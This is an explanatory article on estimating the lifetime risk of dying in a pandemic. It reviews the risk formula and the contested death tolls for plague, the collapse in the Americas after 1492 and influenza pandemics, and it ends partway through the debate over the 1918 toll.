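# Pandemic deaths over the last 2,500 years and the lifetime risk of being killed by a pandemic

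## How a record of deaths becomes a lifetime risk

The lifetime risk of dying in a pandemic is the probability that a pandemic kills a given person before anything else does. Severe pandemics are too rare to estimate this probability from a single lifetime, so researchers use a historical record that begins in 429 BC and includes several waves of plague, a run of influenza pandemics since the eighteenth century and many smaller events. Simple averages over long stretches of this record give a risk of around 1 to 3 percent, but defensible choices about the starting year, the death tolls or which events to include can move the estimate well outside that range.

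An endemic disease is one that a population has all the time, such as malaria in many tropical countries. An outbreak is an unexpected rise in cases. An epidemic is an outbreak that spreads beyond the area where people expect the disease, and a pandemic, under the definitions in *Pandemics Throughout the History*, is an epidemic that has reached more than one continent. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) notes that no definition is universally accepted. Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2021), in *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments*, modelled disease spreading between regions and got different probabilities of a pandemic under different numerical definitions. For estimating a lifetime risk, the working definition includes epidemics that spread across several world regions and the large regional epidemics that historical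 lists usually include.

The sum excludes deaths from endemic disease, however many there are. This rule doesn't settle how to count deaths from a pandemic disease that becomes endemic and keeps killing people every year, as influenza did after 1918. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues count only the acute phase of each event and accept that this makes their totals too low.

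### The calculation

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate of how likely it is. The simplest kind is a count of events. For example, *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* counts three influenza pandemics in a century and estimates one every 33 years. A count is enough for planning a drug stockpile, but it gives mild and catastrophic pandemics equal weight. Estimating the risk of death also requires the number of people each pandemic killed.

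The calculation starts by dividing the deaths in each pandemic by the world population at the time, which gives the fraction killed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives a central estimate of 7.5 million deaths for the Antonine Plague, which struck the Roman world between 165 and 180. That was 3.7 percent of the 202 million people then alive. The same fraction of the world population when the paper was written would be about 283 million people. Using fractions instead of death tolls keeps ancient pandemics from being treated as small merely because fewer people were alive.

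The next step is to choose a reference period, the stretch of history from which the rate will come, and to add up the fractions killed by every pandemic in it. Dividing the sum by the length of the period, T years, gives the annual death rate r:

r = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / T

Last comes the conversion from a year to a lifetime. A person has a chance of 1 − r of getting through any one year without dying in a pandemic. Over L years those chances multiply to (1 − r)^L, which for a small r is almost exactly exp(−rL). The lifetime risk is whatever remains:

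lifetime risk = 1 − exp(−rL)

Cancer statisticians use the same expression. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives it as the way to convert a cumulative rate (here rL) into a cumulative risk, and advises that the rate alone is a very good approximation when the risk is below 10 percent. For most purposes, the lifetime risk is therefore about r times L. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying*, an American table of accident risks, uses this approximation. In 2024 the odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose in the United States were 1 in 6,657, and dividing 6,657 by a life expectancy of 79.0 years gives lifetime odds of 1 in 84.

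Suppose, for example, that a pandemic occurs once a century on average and that each one kills 2 percent of the world's population. Then r is 0.02 divided by 100, which is 0.0002, or 0.02 percent a year. Over 70 years, rL is 0.014 and the full formula gives 0.0139, so the lifetime risk is about 1.4 percent, or one person in 72.

Strictly, the formula ignores that most people die of something else. IARC defines cumulative risk as the risk "in the absence of other causes of death". Setting L to life expectancy corrects for this. Suppose a thousand newborns will live 70 years on average. Some will die at 5 and some at 95, but together they will live 70,000 years. At two pandemic deaths for every 10,000 years of life, 14 of them, or 1.4 percent, will die in a pandemic. Setting L to 100 would raise the answer to 2.0 percent by counting decades that most people never live.

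For common diseases the error can be large. Sasieni, Shelton and colleagues (2011), in *What is the lifetime risk of developing cancer?*, found that the formula gave Scottish men a 50 percent risk of cancer by age 84. After allowing for deaths from other causes and counting only each man's first cancer, they arrived at a best estimate of 40 percent for the lifetime risk. When the risk is one or two percent, the correction matters much less than the uncertainty in r.

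### Living through a pandemic and dying in one

News reports often give the chance that a pandemic will begin during a person's lifetime, which is much larger than the chance of dying in one. In the invented case, a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of beginning in any given year. The chance that at least one begins during a 70-year life is therefore 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50 percent, while the chance of dying in one is still 1.4 percent.

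The lifetime risk is the average number of pandemics per life, 0.7, times the 2 percent risk from each pandemic, which gives 1.4 percent. Multiplying 50 percent by 2 percent gives only 1 percent because it leaves out the repeated risk to people who live through more than one pandemic, about 16 percent of lives in the invented world.

A published case of the confusion goes back to *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), in which Marani, Katul and colleagues analysed epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the share of the world population it killed per year of its duration. They then estimated recurrence times, the average number of years between events of at least a given intensity. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 had been up to that point, they estimated a recurrence time of 59 years. Without lockdowns and similar measures, they estimated,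 COVID-19 might have been eight times as intense, which gave a recurrence time of 209 years. Taking a life of 100 years for simplicity, they calculated the chance of experiencing an event of this greater intensity as 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100, or 38 percent.

Reporters combined an annual risk and a lifetime risk that belong to different events. *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold*, from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, put the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 2 percent in any year and derived the 38 percent lifetime risk from it. But a 2 percent annual chance gives about a 76 percent chance over 70 years. The 38 percent corresponds to an annual chance of roughly 0.5 percent. INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, printed the same two figures and described the 38 percent as the chance of "enduring a pandemic" for anyone born at the turn of the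 century.

"Enduring" is at least the right idea, since the 38 percent is the chance of being alive while such an event happens somewhere in the world, not the chance of dying in it. An epidemic of that intensity lasting one year would kill about 0.26 percent of people, or one in 380. If every event were exactly that size and length, the risk of dying in one over a century would be about 0.13 percent. The true figure would be higher because the 38 percent also covers larger events.

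A "1-in-100 year event" has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year. Some centuries will have two or three such events, and in the invented case more than a third would have none. Madhav and colleagues warn that readers take the phrase to mean that the event comes at regular intervals, and so treat it as a problem for later.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

Using the formula to predict future risk assumes that the rate stays constant. However, Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold between 1600 and 1945. They also calculated that their 38 percent estimate would rise to 76 percent if new diseases emerged three times as often, an increase they consider consistent with recent trends. Madhav and colleagues assume a constant risk when they extend their estimates over several years, but they think the real risk is probably higher because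 of deforestation, air travel and growing contact with wildlife. On the other hand, Our World in Data points out that clean water, rehydration treatment and antibiotics have made cholera far less deadly than it was in the nineteenth century. It is hard to say in advance whether the risk will rise or fall overall. In practice, the debate becomes one about which past period to use, since a longer one includes more pandemics to average over but also centuries before people knew that germs cause disease.

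The calculation also assumes that years are independent, so that a pandemic in one year makes another neither more nor less likely in the next. Real pandemics violate this assumption (the Antonine Plague lasted about fifteen years), but this has little effect on the average risk of dying. Suppose the pandemics in the invented case came in close pairs, one pair every two centuries. The chance of experiencing at least one would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent, but the average risk of dying would hardly change. Fewer people would experience a pandemic, but those who did would usually experience at least two, so the average number per life would still be 0.7. Clustering has a larger effect on the strength of the evidence, because ten pandemics in five pairs give a historian only about as much information as five separate events.

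The annual death rate spreads every death evenly over the whole world, so a plague that killed half of one region and nobody elsewhere can count the same as an influenza that killed a small share of people everywhere. The resulting lifetime risk is for a person of average age, location and health. The National Safety Council likewise cautions that its accident odds describe a population and may not fit any particular member of it.

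The formula also needs a complete and accurate record, which is the condition that history meets least well. According to Our World in Data, poor record-keeping leads people to underestimate how frequent and severe past pandemics were. In the invented case, a thousand years should contain ten pandemics with a combined fraction killed of 20 percent. If two of them left no trace, the recorded total would be 16 percent, and the calculated lifetime risk would be 1.1 percent instead of 1.4 percent. Exaggerated death tolls would have the opposite effect, and Cirillo and Taleb describe historical tolls as often anecdotal, based on citations and vague reports. The world population figures used to calculate the fraction killed are also estimates.

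### Why the method uses the average toll

The risk of dying in a pandemic is the share of people who die in one, so every death counts once, whichever pandemic caused it. The calculation therefore adds up all the deaths and averages them over the years, without using the severity of a typical pandemic.

Economists and insurers reason in the same way. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) multiply the severity of each possible pandemic by its probability in the coming year and add up the products. They do this to put very different events on one scale. The Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 killed about 11,300 people, and a severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many but is much less likely in any given year. Their estimate is about 720,000 expected deaths a year from influenza pandemics, most of them from rare, severe events. Hardly any actual year would have a toll near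 that number. Madhav and colleagues illustrate this with an invented graph covering about seven years, in which an endemic disease that kills in a regular pattern and a pandemic that kills in a single spike have similar yearly averages.

Because this method averages over the whole record, a few events can determine the result. Adding one pandemic that killed 20 percent of humanity to the invented thousand years doubles the total from 20 to 40 percent and the lifetime risk from 1.4 to 2.8 percent, although the typical pandemic on the list still killed 2 percent. The real record is more lopsided. Cirillo and Taleb list 72 events with an average toll of 4.9 million and a median, the toll of the middle event, of only 76,000. A single event accounts for more than a third of all the deaths. Deaths are also concentrated in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, where about one respiratory epidemic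 in seventy accounts for 68 percent of them.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the plain average of such a list is meaningless for inference, since one future event could overturn it, and they object to comparing pandemics with causes of death such as car accidents. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust the estimate but a weaker objection to the quantity itself, because a 1.4 percent chance of death is the same size whatever the cause. Some risks are known better than others, though. The 1 in 84 risk for opioid overdoses rests on about 51,000 deaths in one year and can be checked against the next year's count. A pandemic estimate of similar size rests mainly on the tolls of a handful of very large events, several of them from centuries when nobody kept a register of deaths.

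## Plague and other pandemics before 1700: chronicles, tax records, graves and pollen

Most of the pandemic deaths on the historical lists occurred before 1700. When Cirillo and Taleb rescale the tolls of their 72 events to today's population, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth make up about 80 percent of the total. Adding the Antonine Plague and three epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico brings the share to 90 percent. No state registered deaths across the regions these epidemics struck, so each toll has to be reconstructed from other evidence. For the two largest events, the highest estimates are several times the lowest.

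### How historians reconstruct a death toll

The oldest figures come from chroniclers. The best-documented outbreak of the Plague of Justinian struck Constantinople, the capital of the Byzantine Empire, in 542, and two eyewitnesses described it. John of Ephesus estimated 300,000 deaths in the city and claimed that officials had stopped counting at 230,000. Procopius wrote that the outbreak lasted four months, about three of them at full strength, and that deaths reached 5,000 a day and later more than 10,000. White and Mordechai (2020), in *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, put the city's population at 500,000. Three months at 5,000 deaths a day would have killed 450,000 people, and three months at 10,000 a day would have killed 900,000, more than lived there. Procopius probably meant only the worst days, but he did not record how many there were. White and Mordechai conclude that his account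 cannot yield precise numbers.

Landlords, tax collectors and priests in late medieval Europe kept lists of people, and historians compare the lists from before and after an epidemic to estimate a death rate for the people on them. Our World in Data points out that this method can overstate the toll by including other changes in those years, and understate it by missing any fall in deaths from other causes. Older estimates for the Black Death relied heavily on records of the nobility, who ate better and lived in cleaner conditions than their tenants and probably died at lower rates. Church burial registers record deaths directly, and Roosen and Curtis (2018), in *Dangers of Noncritical Use of Historical Plague Data*, recommend them for comparing towns with villages. But the registers they recommend date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, too late for the largest events.

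Graves can show which disease was present. Plague leaves no marks on bone, so geneticists drill into teeth, where blood vessels once ran, and look for DNA from *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. A positive result confirms that the person had plague, but it doesn't give a death rate, because nobody knows how many other victims were buried elsewhere or how many people survived.

Pollen provides a check that doesn't depend on written records. It settles in lakes and wetlands in layers that researchers can date with radiocarbon. If plague killed half the people who worked the land, the layers formed after the epidemic should contain less cereal pollen and more pollen from shrubs and young trees, which take over abandoned fields within five to ten years. But no method yet converts a pollen count into a number of people.

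Estimates of deaths in early pandemics, whatever evidence they use, usually multiply a death rate from one place by the population of a much larger one. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, an article on catastrophic risks, reports Muehlhauser's estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave of the Plague of Justinian. Muehlhauser took the historian Dionysios Stathakopoulos's estimate of a 20 percent death rate in Constantinople and applied it to the whole empire, which implies a population of about 28 million. The estimate is too high if villages had a lower death rate than the capital. It also leaves out deaths beyond the empire's borders, which makes it too low as a world total.

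### The Antonine Plague

For the Antonine Plague, which was probably smallpox, Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 5 to 10 million deaths, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the world's population. This is the narrowest range among the four large events, but its narrowness is weak evidence of accuracy. Cirillo and Taleb took their tolls largely from reference lists, including Wikipedia's list of epidemics. Where a source gave a single figure, they entered it as the low, central and high estimate. The third-century Plague of Cyprian therefore appears as 1 million deaths with no range, although nobody counted the victims of either plague.

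### The Plague of Justinian

Cirillo and Taleb give 25 to 100 million deaths for this event, with a central estimate of 62.5 million, and similar numbers are common in medical reviews. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* repeats a range of 15 to 100 million and equates it with 25 to 60 percent of the empire's population. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* gives 20 million for the Mediterranean basin. *Pandemic Events Caused by Bacteria Throughout Human History* gives almost 100 million, but it also calls the event "the black death" and says it killed half of Europe, so it seems to confuse two pandemics eight centuries apart.

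These figures are hard to reconcile. If the empire had 28 million people, as Muehlhauser's estimate implies, 100 million deaths would require plague to have killed all of them and another 72 million people elsewhere. Deaths in Persia and western Europe would account for some of the 72 million. So would deaths in the later waves, which continued until about 750, but Cirillo and Taleb date the event to 541 and 542 alone.

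White and Mordechai use "maximalists" for historians who accept that the plague killed a quarter to a half of the empire's people, and trace their estimates to anecdotes in the chronicles and simple comparisons with the Black Death. Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) made the main challenge to these estimates in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?*, reasoning that a catastrophe on that scale should be visible in evidence independent of the chronicles. *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* (Mordechai, 2020) describes their method. They collected the texts for eighteen waves of plague, counted the words each text gave to the disease and rated how fully it described the symptoms. Most gave it few words and little or no description. They then assembled closely dated series, including inscriptions, Egyptian papyri, coins, laws, graves with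 several bodies and cereal pollen. No series changed direction at 541. Shared graves became more common, but the increase began well before the plague arrived. The group concluded that some cities had suffered badly and many others had not, and that the effect on the empire's population was inconsequential.

Peter Sarris, a Cambridge historian, replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). According to the University of Cambridge, he considers word counts misleading, because Procopius was writing a military history and interrupted it to describe the plague at length. He also reads the laws differently. Justinian issued a burst of legislation between 542 and 545, including emergency support for bankers in March 542 and a law of 544 that tried to hold down wages as workers exploited a labour shortage. The state also issued lightweight gold coins, the first reduction in the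 gold currency since its introduction in the fourth century.

Sarris's evidence makes it hard to believe that the plague was trivial, at least in the places the government cared most about. But it doesn't give a death rate, and the empire already had fiscal problems, so plague may not be the only reason the coins became lighter. The evidence of Mordechai and colleagues can't rule out the loss of a tenth of the population, because the empire could still have struck coins and carved inscriptions at much the same pace. A loss of half would be much harder to miss, particularly in the pollen record, where the Black Death left a mark in the regions it hit hardest.

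Mischa Meier, a German historian of antiquity, also criticised the 2019 study. *Four New Horsemen* cites him among the scholars who estimate that the empire lost 33 to 50 percent of its population over several waves between 541 and 600. Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues replied to him in *Quantitative Analysis and Plagued Assumptions* (2020), and Newfield and Izdebski replied again in *Doing history*. By then the dispute was partly about whether the group was telling other historians how to work, which it denied.

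Smaller pieces of evidence support both sides. Eisenberg and Mordechai (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague: an interdisciplinary review*, cite a study of dated Greek epitaphs from Palestine and Arabia in which 541 has twice as many dead as any other year between 300 and 699, but the spike consists of only sixteen people. They also note that several entries for the first outbreak in Stathakopoulos's catalogue of epidemics rest on circumstantial evidence. White and Mordechai simulated the outbreak in Constantinople. In their model, using their best guesses for how rats, fleas and people pass on the infection, bubonic plague killed more than half the city. That is more than the maximalists propose, but the outbreak also ended sooner than Procopius described. Plague that spread only through the air between people killed few. Small changes in the assumptions altered the results so much that the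 simulations cannot show which camp is right.

Genetic work has settled that the disease was plague and extended its known reach. Keller, Spyrou and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification*, recovered the bacterium from sites across western Europe, including Edix Hill, a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire about 3,500 kilometres from the Egyptian port where chroniclers first recorded the disease. The first genetic evidence from the eastern Mediterranean came from Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*. They tested teeth from a mass grave at Jerash, in modern Jordan, where about 150 adults and 80 children were laid in two chambers of a disused racecourse between roughly 550 and 660. Five people's teeth contained plague DNA, and the genomes were almost identical,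 as expected if everyone had caught the disease in a single outbreak.

A follow-up study in 2026 concluded that the bodies had gone into the grave within days or weeks, according to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at an Elusive Ancient Plague*. Surviving accounts of the plague do not mention Jerash, despite its mass burial, which weakens the inference that few people died where texts don't mention deaths. The grave still provides little evidence about the total death toll. The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives the city's population as about 10,000 by the end of the sixth century, down from 25,000 in the third, so 230 bodies amount to roughly 2 percent of the inhabitants. That is a minimum for one outbreak in one town, since other victims may lie in other graves. The University of South Florida, where the team works, describes an outbreak that "killed millions", but that number comes from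 the older literature and not from Jerash.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a death toll in the millions for the first wave. A toll in the tens of millions would require heavy losses across the countryside, which pollen from the period does not show. No archaeological evidence supports a toll of 100 million.

### The Black Death

Historians have much more evidence for the Black Death, and their estimates of its death toll have risen over time. Nineteenth-century writers, relying on narrative sources, estimated that it killed a quarter of Europe's people or more. Modern estimates collected by Our World in Data are 39 percent of western Europe (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama), 40 percent of Europe (Christakos and colleagues), 51 to 58 percent (John Aberth) and more than 60 percent (Ole Benedictow). Our World in Data uses 50 to 60 percent, or about 50 million deaths between 1346 and 1353.

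Benedictow and Aberth base their higher figures on parish, tax and court records that earlier historians did not have. The records cover hundreds of communities, from hamlets to cities, and include the poor, who were missing from lists of nobles. Both argue that villages fared no better than towns because rats and fleas were plentiful in each. But the studied communities are mostly in parts of Spain, Italy, France and England, and the estimate for the rest of the continent is extrapolated from them.

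Estimates of the death toll depend as much on the assumed population as on the death rate. Adapa and colleagues cite 80 million deaths, or 65 percent of Europe, which implies a population of about 123 million. A toll of 50 million at a death rate of 50 to 60 percent implies 83 to 100 million. The 30-million difference between the two tolls comes more from different guesses about Europe's population than from different death rates.

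Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, tested the extrapolation with pollen. They gathered 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries and grouped the sites into 21 historical regions. To compare sites with very different vegetation, they measured how far each type of pollen at a site departed from its average there between 1250 and 1450. They then compared the century before the Black Death with the century after it, and resampled the data 10,000 times to judge which changes were larger than chance would produce.

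Izdebski and colleagues first tested the pollen evidence on two places whose history was already known. Earlier research had found that farming contracted in the uplands of southern Sweden after the plague, while Poland grew throughout the fourteenth century. The pollen matched both histories, as did receipts from Peter's pence, a tax that both countries paid to the pope. Across the whole continent, cereal farming fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, woodland that takes decades to establish also spread. But cereal farming held steady or increased in much of central and eastern Europe, in Ireland and in several regions of Iberia. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to apply one region's death rate to another, as is commonly done.

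They add two reasons to expect the older estimates to be too high. Many of the best sources describe towns, where crowding may have made plague worse, but 75 to 95 percent of people in every European region lived in the countryside. And the loss of half of Europe's population would far exceed the losses in India and China during the late nineteenth-century plague pandemic, which has the best mortality data of any plague pandemic.

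The pollen samples are on average 58 years apart, which is too coarse to separate the Black Death from the plague that returned around 1360. If the later outbreak caused some of the decline in farming, the Black Death killed fewer people than the full decline would imply. The area farmed also depends on migration and policy as well as deaths. Poland was settling uncultivated land at the time, and a region doing that might lose a fair number of people and still sow more grain. The method is therefore better at ruling out the loss of half a region's people than the loss of a seventh. It can't be used for central and northern England or the Low Countries, which have too few good pollen sites.

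Izdebski and colleagues do not propose a new toll, but a hypothetical example shows how much regional differences could lower the estimate. If half of Europe's 90 million people lived in regions that lost 55 percent and the other half in regions that lost 15 percent, the average loss would be 35 percent and the toll about 32 million instead of 50 million.

Very few estimates exist of Black Death deaths outside Europe. Chronicles describe large outbreaks in western Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and historians have only recently begun to trace the pandemic in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Adapa and colleagues cite at least 25 million deaths for Asia and Africa together. Our World in Data gives no global figure. Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 75 to 200 million deaths worldwide, with a central estimate of 137.5 million. If 50 million people died in Europe, the central estimate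 implies 87.5 million deaths elsewhere, a number based mostly on the assumption that Asia and Africa fared like the worst-hit parts of Europe.

### The Americas after 1492

Koch, Brierley and colleagues estimated in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival* (2019) that the population of the Americas fell from about 54 million before Columbus to 5.6 million in 1600. Our World in Data uses this estimate. The decline of about 48 million was roughly a tenth of the world's population in 1500.

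The starting population is the most disputed figure. Twentieth-century estimates ranged from about 8 million, by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, to around 100 million, by Henry Dobyns. No census existed, and diseases may have travelled ahead of the Europeans, so the first written figures may describe communities that had already shrunk. Archaeological evidence of how much land people farmed and how many houses they built has tended to raise the estimates, but the results depend on assumptions such as what share of a settlement's houses were occupied at the same time. Koch and colleagues' estimate of 54 million agrees with another reconstruction from land use and is close to an older one by Russell Thornton, who used death records and epidemiological modelling.

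Even an exact figure for the population decline would not be a death toll from disease, because smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus arrived together with conquest, forced labour and enslavement, and the decline includes the effects of all of them. These causes also made one another worse, since hungry and displaced people are more likely to die of an infection. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 in any case, and the population collapsed because deaths exceeded births for a century. As a count of deaths, the figure of 48 million wrongly includes children who were never born because their would-be parents had died, and it omits children born after 1492 who died in epidemics.

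Cirillo and Taleb avoid the problem by listing separate epidemics. For Mexico, they list smallpox in 1520 (5 to 8 million deaths) and two outbreaks of *cocoliztli*, a disease of uncertain cause, in 1545–1548 (5 to 15 million) and 1576–1580 (2 to 2.5 million). The three total 12 to 25.5 million deaths. Their only other epidemic in the Americas before 1700 is a small one in New England, so deaths in the Andes, the Caribbean and Brazil count as zero.

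### Gaps in the catalogues

Every list of epidemics has the same gaps as its sources. Cirillo and Taleb's list has no epidemics between 426 BC and AD 165 or between 737 and 1331. It includes none specific to China, India or sub-Saharan Africa before 1700. Its next plague entry after the Black Death is London in 1562, but according to Roosen and Curtis, plague returned to north-western Europe every 11 or 12 years in the later fourteenth century and every 15 to 20 years by the late fifteenth. These omissions all lower the death toll calculated from the list.

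Larger catalogues exist for plague, but they have a different problem. Jean-Noël Biraben, a French scholar, compiled the most heavily used one in the 1970s, and in 2012 Büntgen and colleagues published a digital version with 6,929 entries for the years 1347 to 1900. Other scientists then used it to link plague to trade routes, navigable rivers, war and climate. Roosen and Curtis object that Biraben recorded mentions of plague in the documents he could find while working in Paris, rather than outbreaks. His list has 90 mentions for Paris between 1347 and 1760 but three for Soissons, a town about 100 kilometres away. If each mention were a new outbreak, Paris would have had one every three and a half years until plague left northern France in the 1660s.

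France looks like the centre of European plague on maps made from Biraben's list, and the Low Countries look almost untouched. Historians once believed the Black Death had largely spared the Low Countries, until archival research revealed outbreaks in many parts of the region. Biraben rarely cited his documents, so his entries are hard to check. Some may not be plague, since medieval writers used *peste* and *pestilentia* for many afflictions. The "plague" of 1437–1440 came with extreme cold and failed harvests, and was more likely a waterborne infection.

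A catalogue like this overstates plague in cities and understates it in small towns and villages. It cannot be used to estimate a death toll, because an entry for a few suspicious deaths counts the same as one for an epidemic that emptied a district.

### Dividing by the world's population

Calculating the fraction killed also requires an estimate of how many people were alive, which for the ancient world is also a reconstruction. Cirillo and Taleb use 50 million for 429 BC, 202 million for AD 165 and 226 million for 735. If all three were right, the population would have grown about twelve times as fast in the first interval as in the second, so the earliest number is probably too low. This matters little, since that number is used only for the Plague of Athens, which killed fewer than 100,000 people.

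For the large events, errors in the population estimates partly cancel. When a historian calculates a death toll by multiplying a death rate by a regional population, dividing that toll by the world population gives the death rate times the region's share of humanity. If the same method overstates both populations by a fifth, the fraction killed doesn't change. The errors may not cancel when the two populations come from different sources, as they usually do in a list that takes its death tolls from one source and its world populations from another.

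With Cirillo and Taleb's world populations, the estimates for the four large events give these fractions:

| Event | Low toll | High toll | World population | Fraction killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonine Plague | 5 million | 10 million | 202 million | 2.5–5% |
| Plague of Justinian | 5.6 million (first wave, empire only) | 100 million | 213 million | 3–47% |
| Black Death | 36 million (40% of 90 million Europeans) | 200 million | 392 million | 9–51% |
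| Americas, 1492–1600 | 12 million (three Mexican epidemics) | 48 million (all causes) | 461 million | 3–10% |

Mordechai and colleagues think the Plague of Justinian had a smaller effect on population than even the low figure implies, but they give no number. If the high figure for either the Plague of Justinian or the Black Death is right, that pandemic killed about half of humanity.

Lists that need one number per event tend to use the midpoint of the estimates, which for ranges this wide is proportionally closer to the high end. Cirillo and Taleb's 62.5 million for Justinian is 2.5 times their low estimate of 25 million, but their high estimate of 100 million is only 1.6 times the midpoint. The geometric mean would be 50 million, which is twice the low estimate and half the high one.

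Central estimates from lists like Cirillo and Taleb's are more likely to be too high than too low for the years before 1700, because inflated tolls for the famous pandemics probably outweigh the epidemics that nobody recorded. Halving their central estimates for the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death would remove deaths equal to 32 percent of the world population, with each toll measured against the population of its time. It would take nearly nine unrecorded epidemics, each as deadly as the Antonine Plague, to offset that. Their list has two gaps of almost six centuries each and lacks records from several continents, so it could be missing some epidemics of that size, but probably not nine. A lifetime risk based on these estimates is therefore likely to be too high as well.

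## Influenza, HIV and COVID-19: death registers and excess deaths since 1700

During the nineteenth century, more and more governments began to register deaths and their causes. England and Wales have influenza death rates for every year from 1838, and British India published regular mortality statistics from the 1860s. Historians of later pandemics can therefore start from counted deaths in some countries, but they still have to estimate deaths elsewhere. For the 1918 pandemic, the deadliest influenza pandemic on record, they have to estimate deaths in much of Asia and Africa, and published tolls range from 17 million to 100 million.

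### Excess deaths

The simplest toll counts confirmed deaths, meaning deaths that officials attribute to the disease, but it misses many victims. In 1918 no test for influenza existed, and most of the dead probably had bacterial pneumonia that followed the virus. Officials in India recorded most influenza deaths under "fevers", a heading they also used for malaria. A century later many countries tested few people for COVID-19, and some still do not record causes of death reliably.

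Researchers now prefer excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect without the pandemic. The calculation needs only a count of deaths from all causes, so nobody has to diagnose anyone. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, explain it with an invented country. Its yearly deaths per 100,000 people were:

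| 1916 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 3,500 | 5,800 | 4,600 | 4,500 | 4,400 |

Even with a complete death register, the excess for 1918 depends on which years are used as the baseline. It is 2,300 per 100,000 measured against 1917, the year with the fewest deaths, 1,300 against 1920, and 1,775 against the average of the two years before and the two years after the pandemic. In a country of 10 million people, these rates would mean 230,000, 130,000 or 177,500 excess deaths.

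Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full. Changes in other causes of death, such as war or famine, distort the figure, as they do in comparisons of medieval tax lists. These errors matter little when a pandemic doubles the death rate, but a great deal when it raises the rate by 2 percent.

### Counting influenza pandemics

Scientists first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933, so historians identify earlier pandemics from reports of sudden fever and cough that made much of a town ill within weeks and spread between countries within months. From the nineteenth century, they can also use jumps in registered deaths. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* (Schroeder, Lazarakis and colleagues, 2023) lists five recognised pandemics between 1838 and 2000, beginning in 1847, 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968. Our World in Data counts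 seven in the last two hundred years. Historians usually add at least two from the eighteenth century, which began in 1729 and 1781, so the total since 1700 is about nine. The count depends on how far an outbreak must spread to qualify as a pandemic.

Global death tolls exist only for the pandemics since 1889, so a sum of recorded deaths counts the earlier ones as zero. For each of the five later pandemics, the table gives the range of estimated deaths and the fraction of the world's population at the time that it killed.

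| Pandemic | Deaths | World population | Fraction killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1890 | 3.7–5.1 million | 1.5 billion | 0.25–0.34% |
| 1918–1920 | 17.4–100 million | 1.83 billion | 0.95–5.5% |
| 1957–1958 | 1.7–2.7 million | 2.9 billion | 0.06–0.09% |
| 1968–1969 | 2–3.8 million | 3.6 billion | 0.06–0.11% |
| 2009–2010 | 0.13–1.87 million | 6.9 billion | 0.002–0.03% |

The figures for 1889, 1957 and 1968 come from Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, who calculated excess deaths in countries with good registers and applied the average rate to the whole world. They made these estimates to test their method for 1918 and suspected they were too high, because much of the excess was among the youngest and oldest people, and they expected a pandemic to kill mainly people aged 20 to 60. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) also reports an older estimate for 1889 of only 1 million deaths, even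 though that estimate covers the years to 1894.

Laboratories could identify the virus in the 2009 influenza pandemic, but the highest estimate of deaths is still fourteen times the lowest. Several groups modelled the toll, but the small number of deaths made this harder. More than 50 million people die in an ordinary year, so a pandemic that kills a few hundred thousand raises the total by less than 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Seasonal influenza alone kills about 389,000 people in an average year, more than the lower estimates for the 2009 pandemic.

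The four smaller pandemics make little difference to the lifetime risk. Together they killed between 0.4 and 0.6 percent of the world's people, and the uncertainty about the 1918 death toll is several times larger.

### The dispute over 1918

The figure of 50 million comes from *Updating the Accounts* (Johnson and Mueller, 2002). Johnson and Mueller gathered published estimates country by country, asked other researchers for their opinions, and arrived at 48.8 million. Some of the country estimates are excess deaths, some are counts of registered influenza deaths, and some apply the death rate of one group or city to a whole country. The upper figure of 100 million is Johnson and Mueller's judgement that, because so many deaths went unrecorded, the true toll might be twice as high.

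The continental totals in their tables add up to between 32 and 42 million, and Johnson and Mueller do not explain why their global total is larger. Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, interprets the range of 50 to 100 million as the lower figures corrected for unregistered deaths and missing countries.

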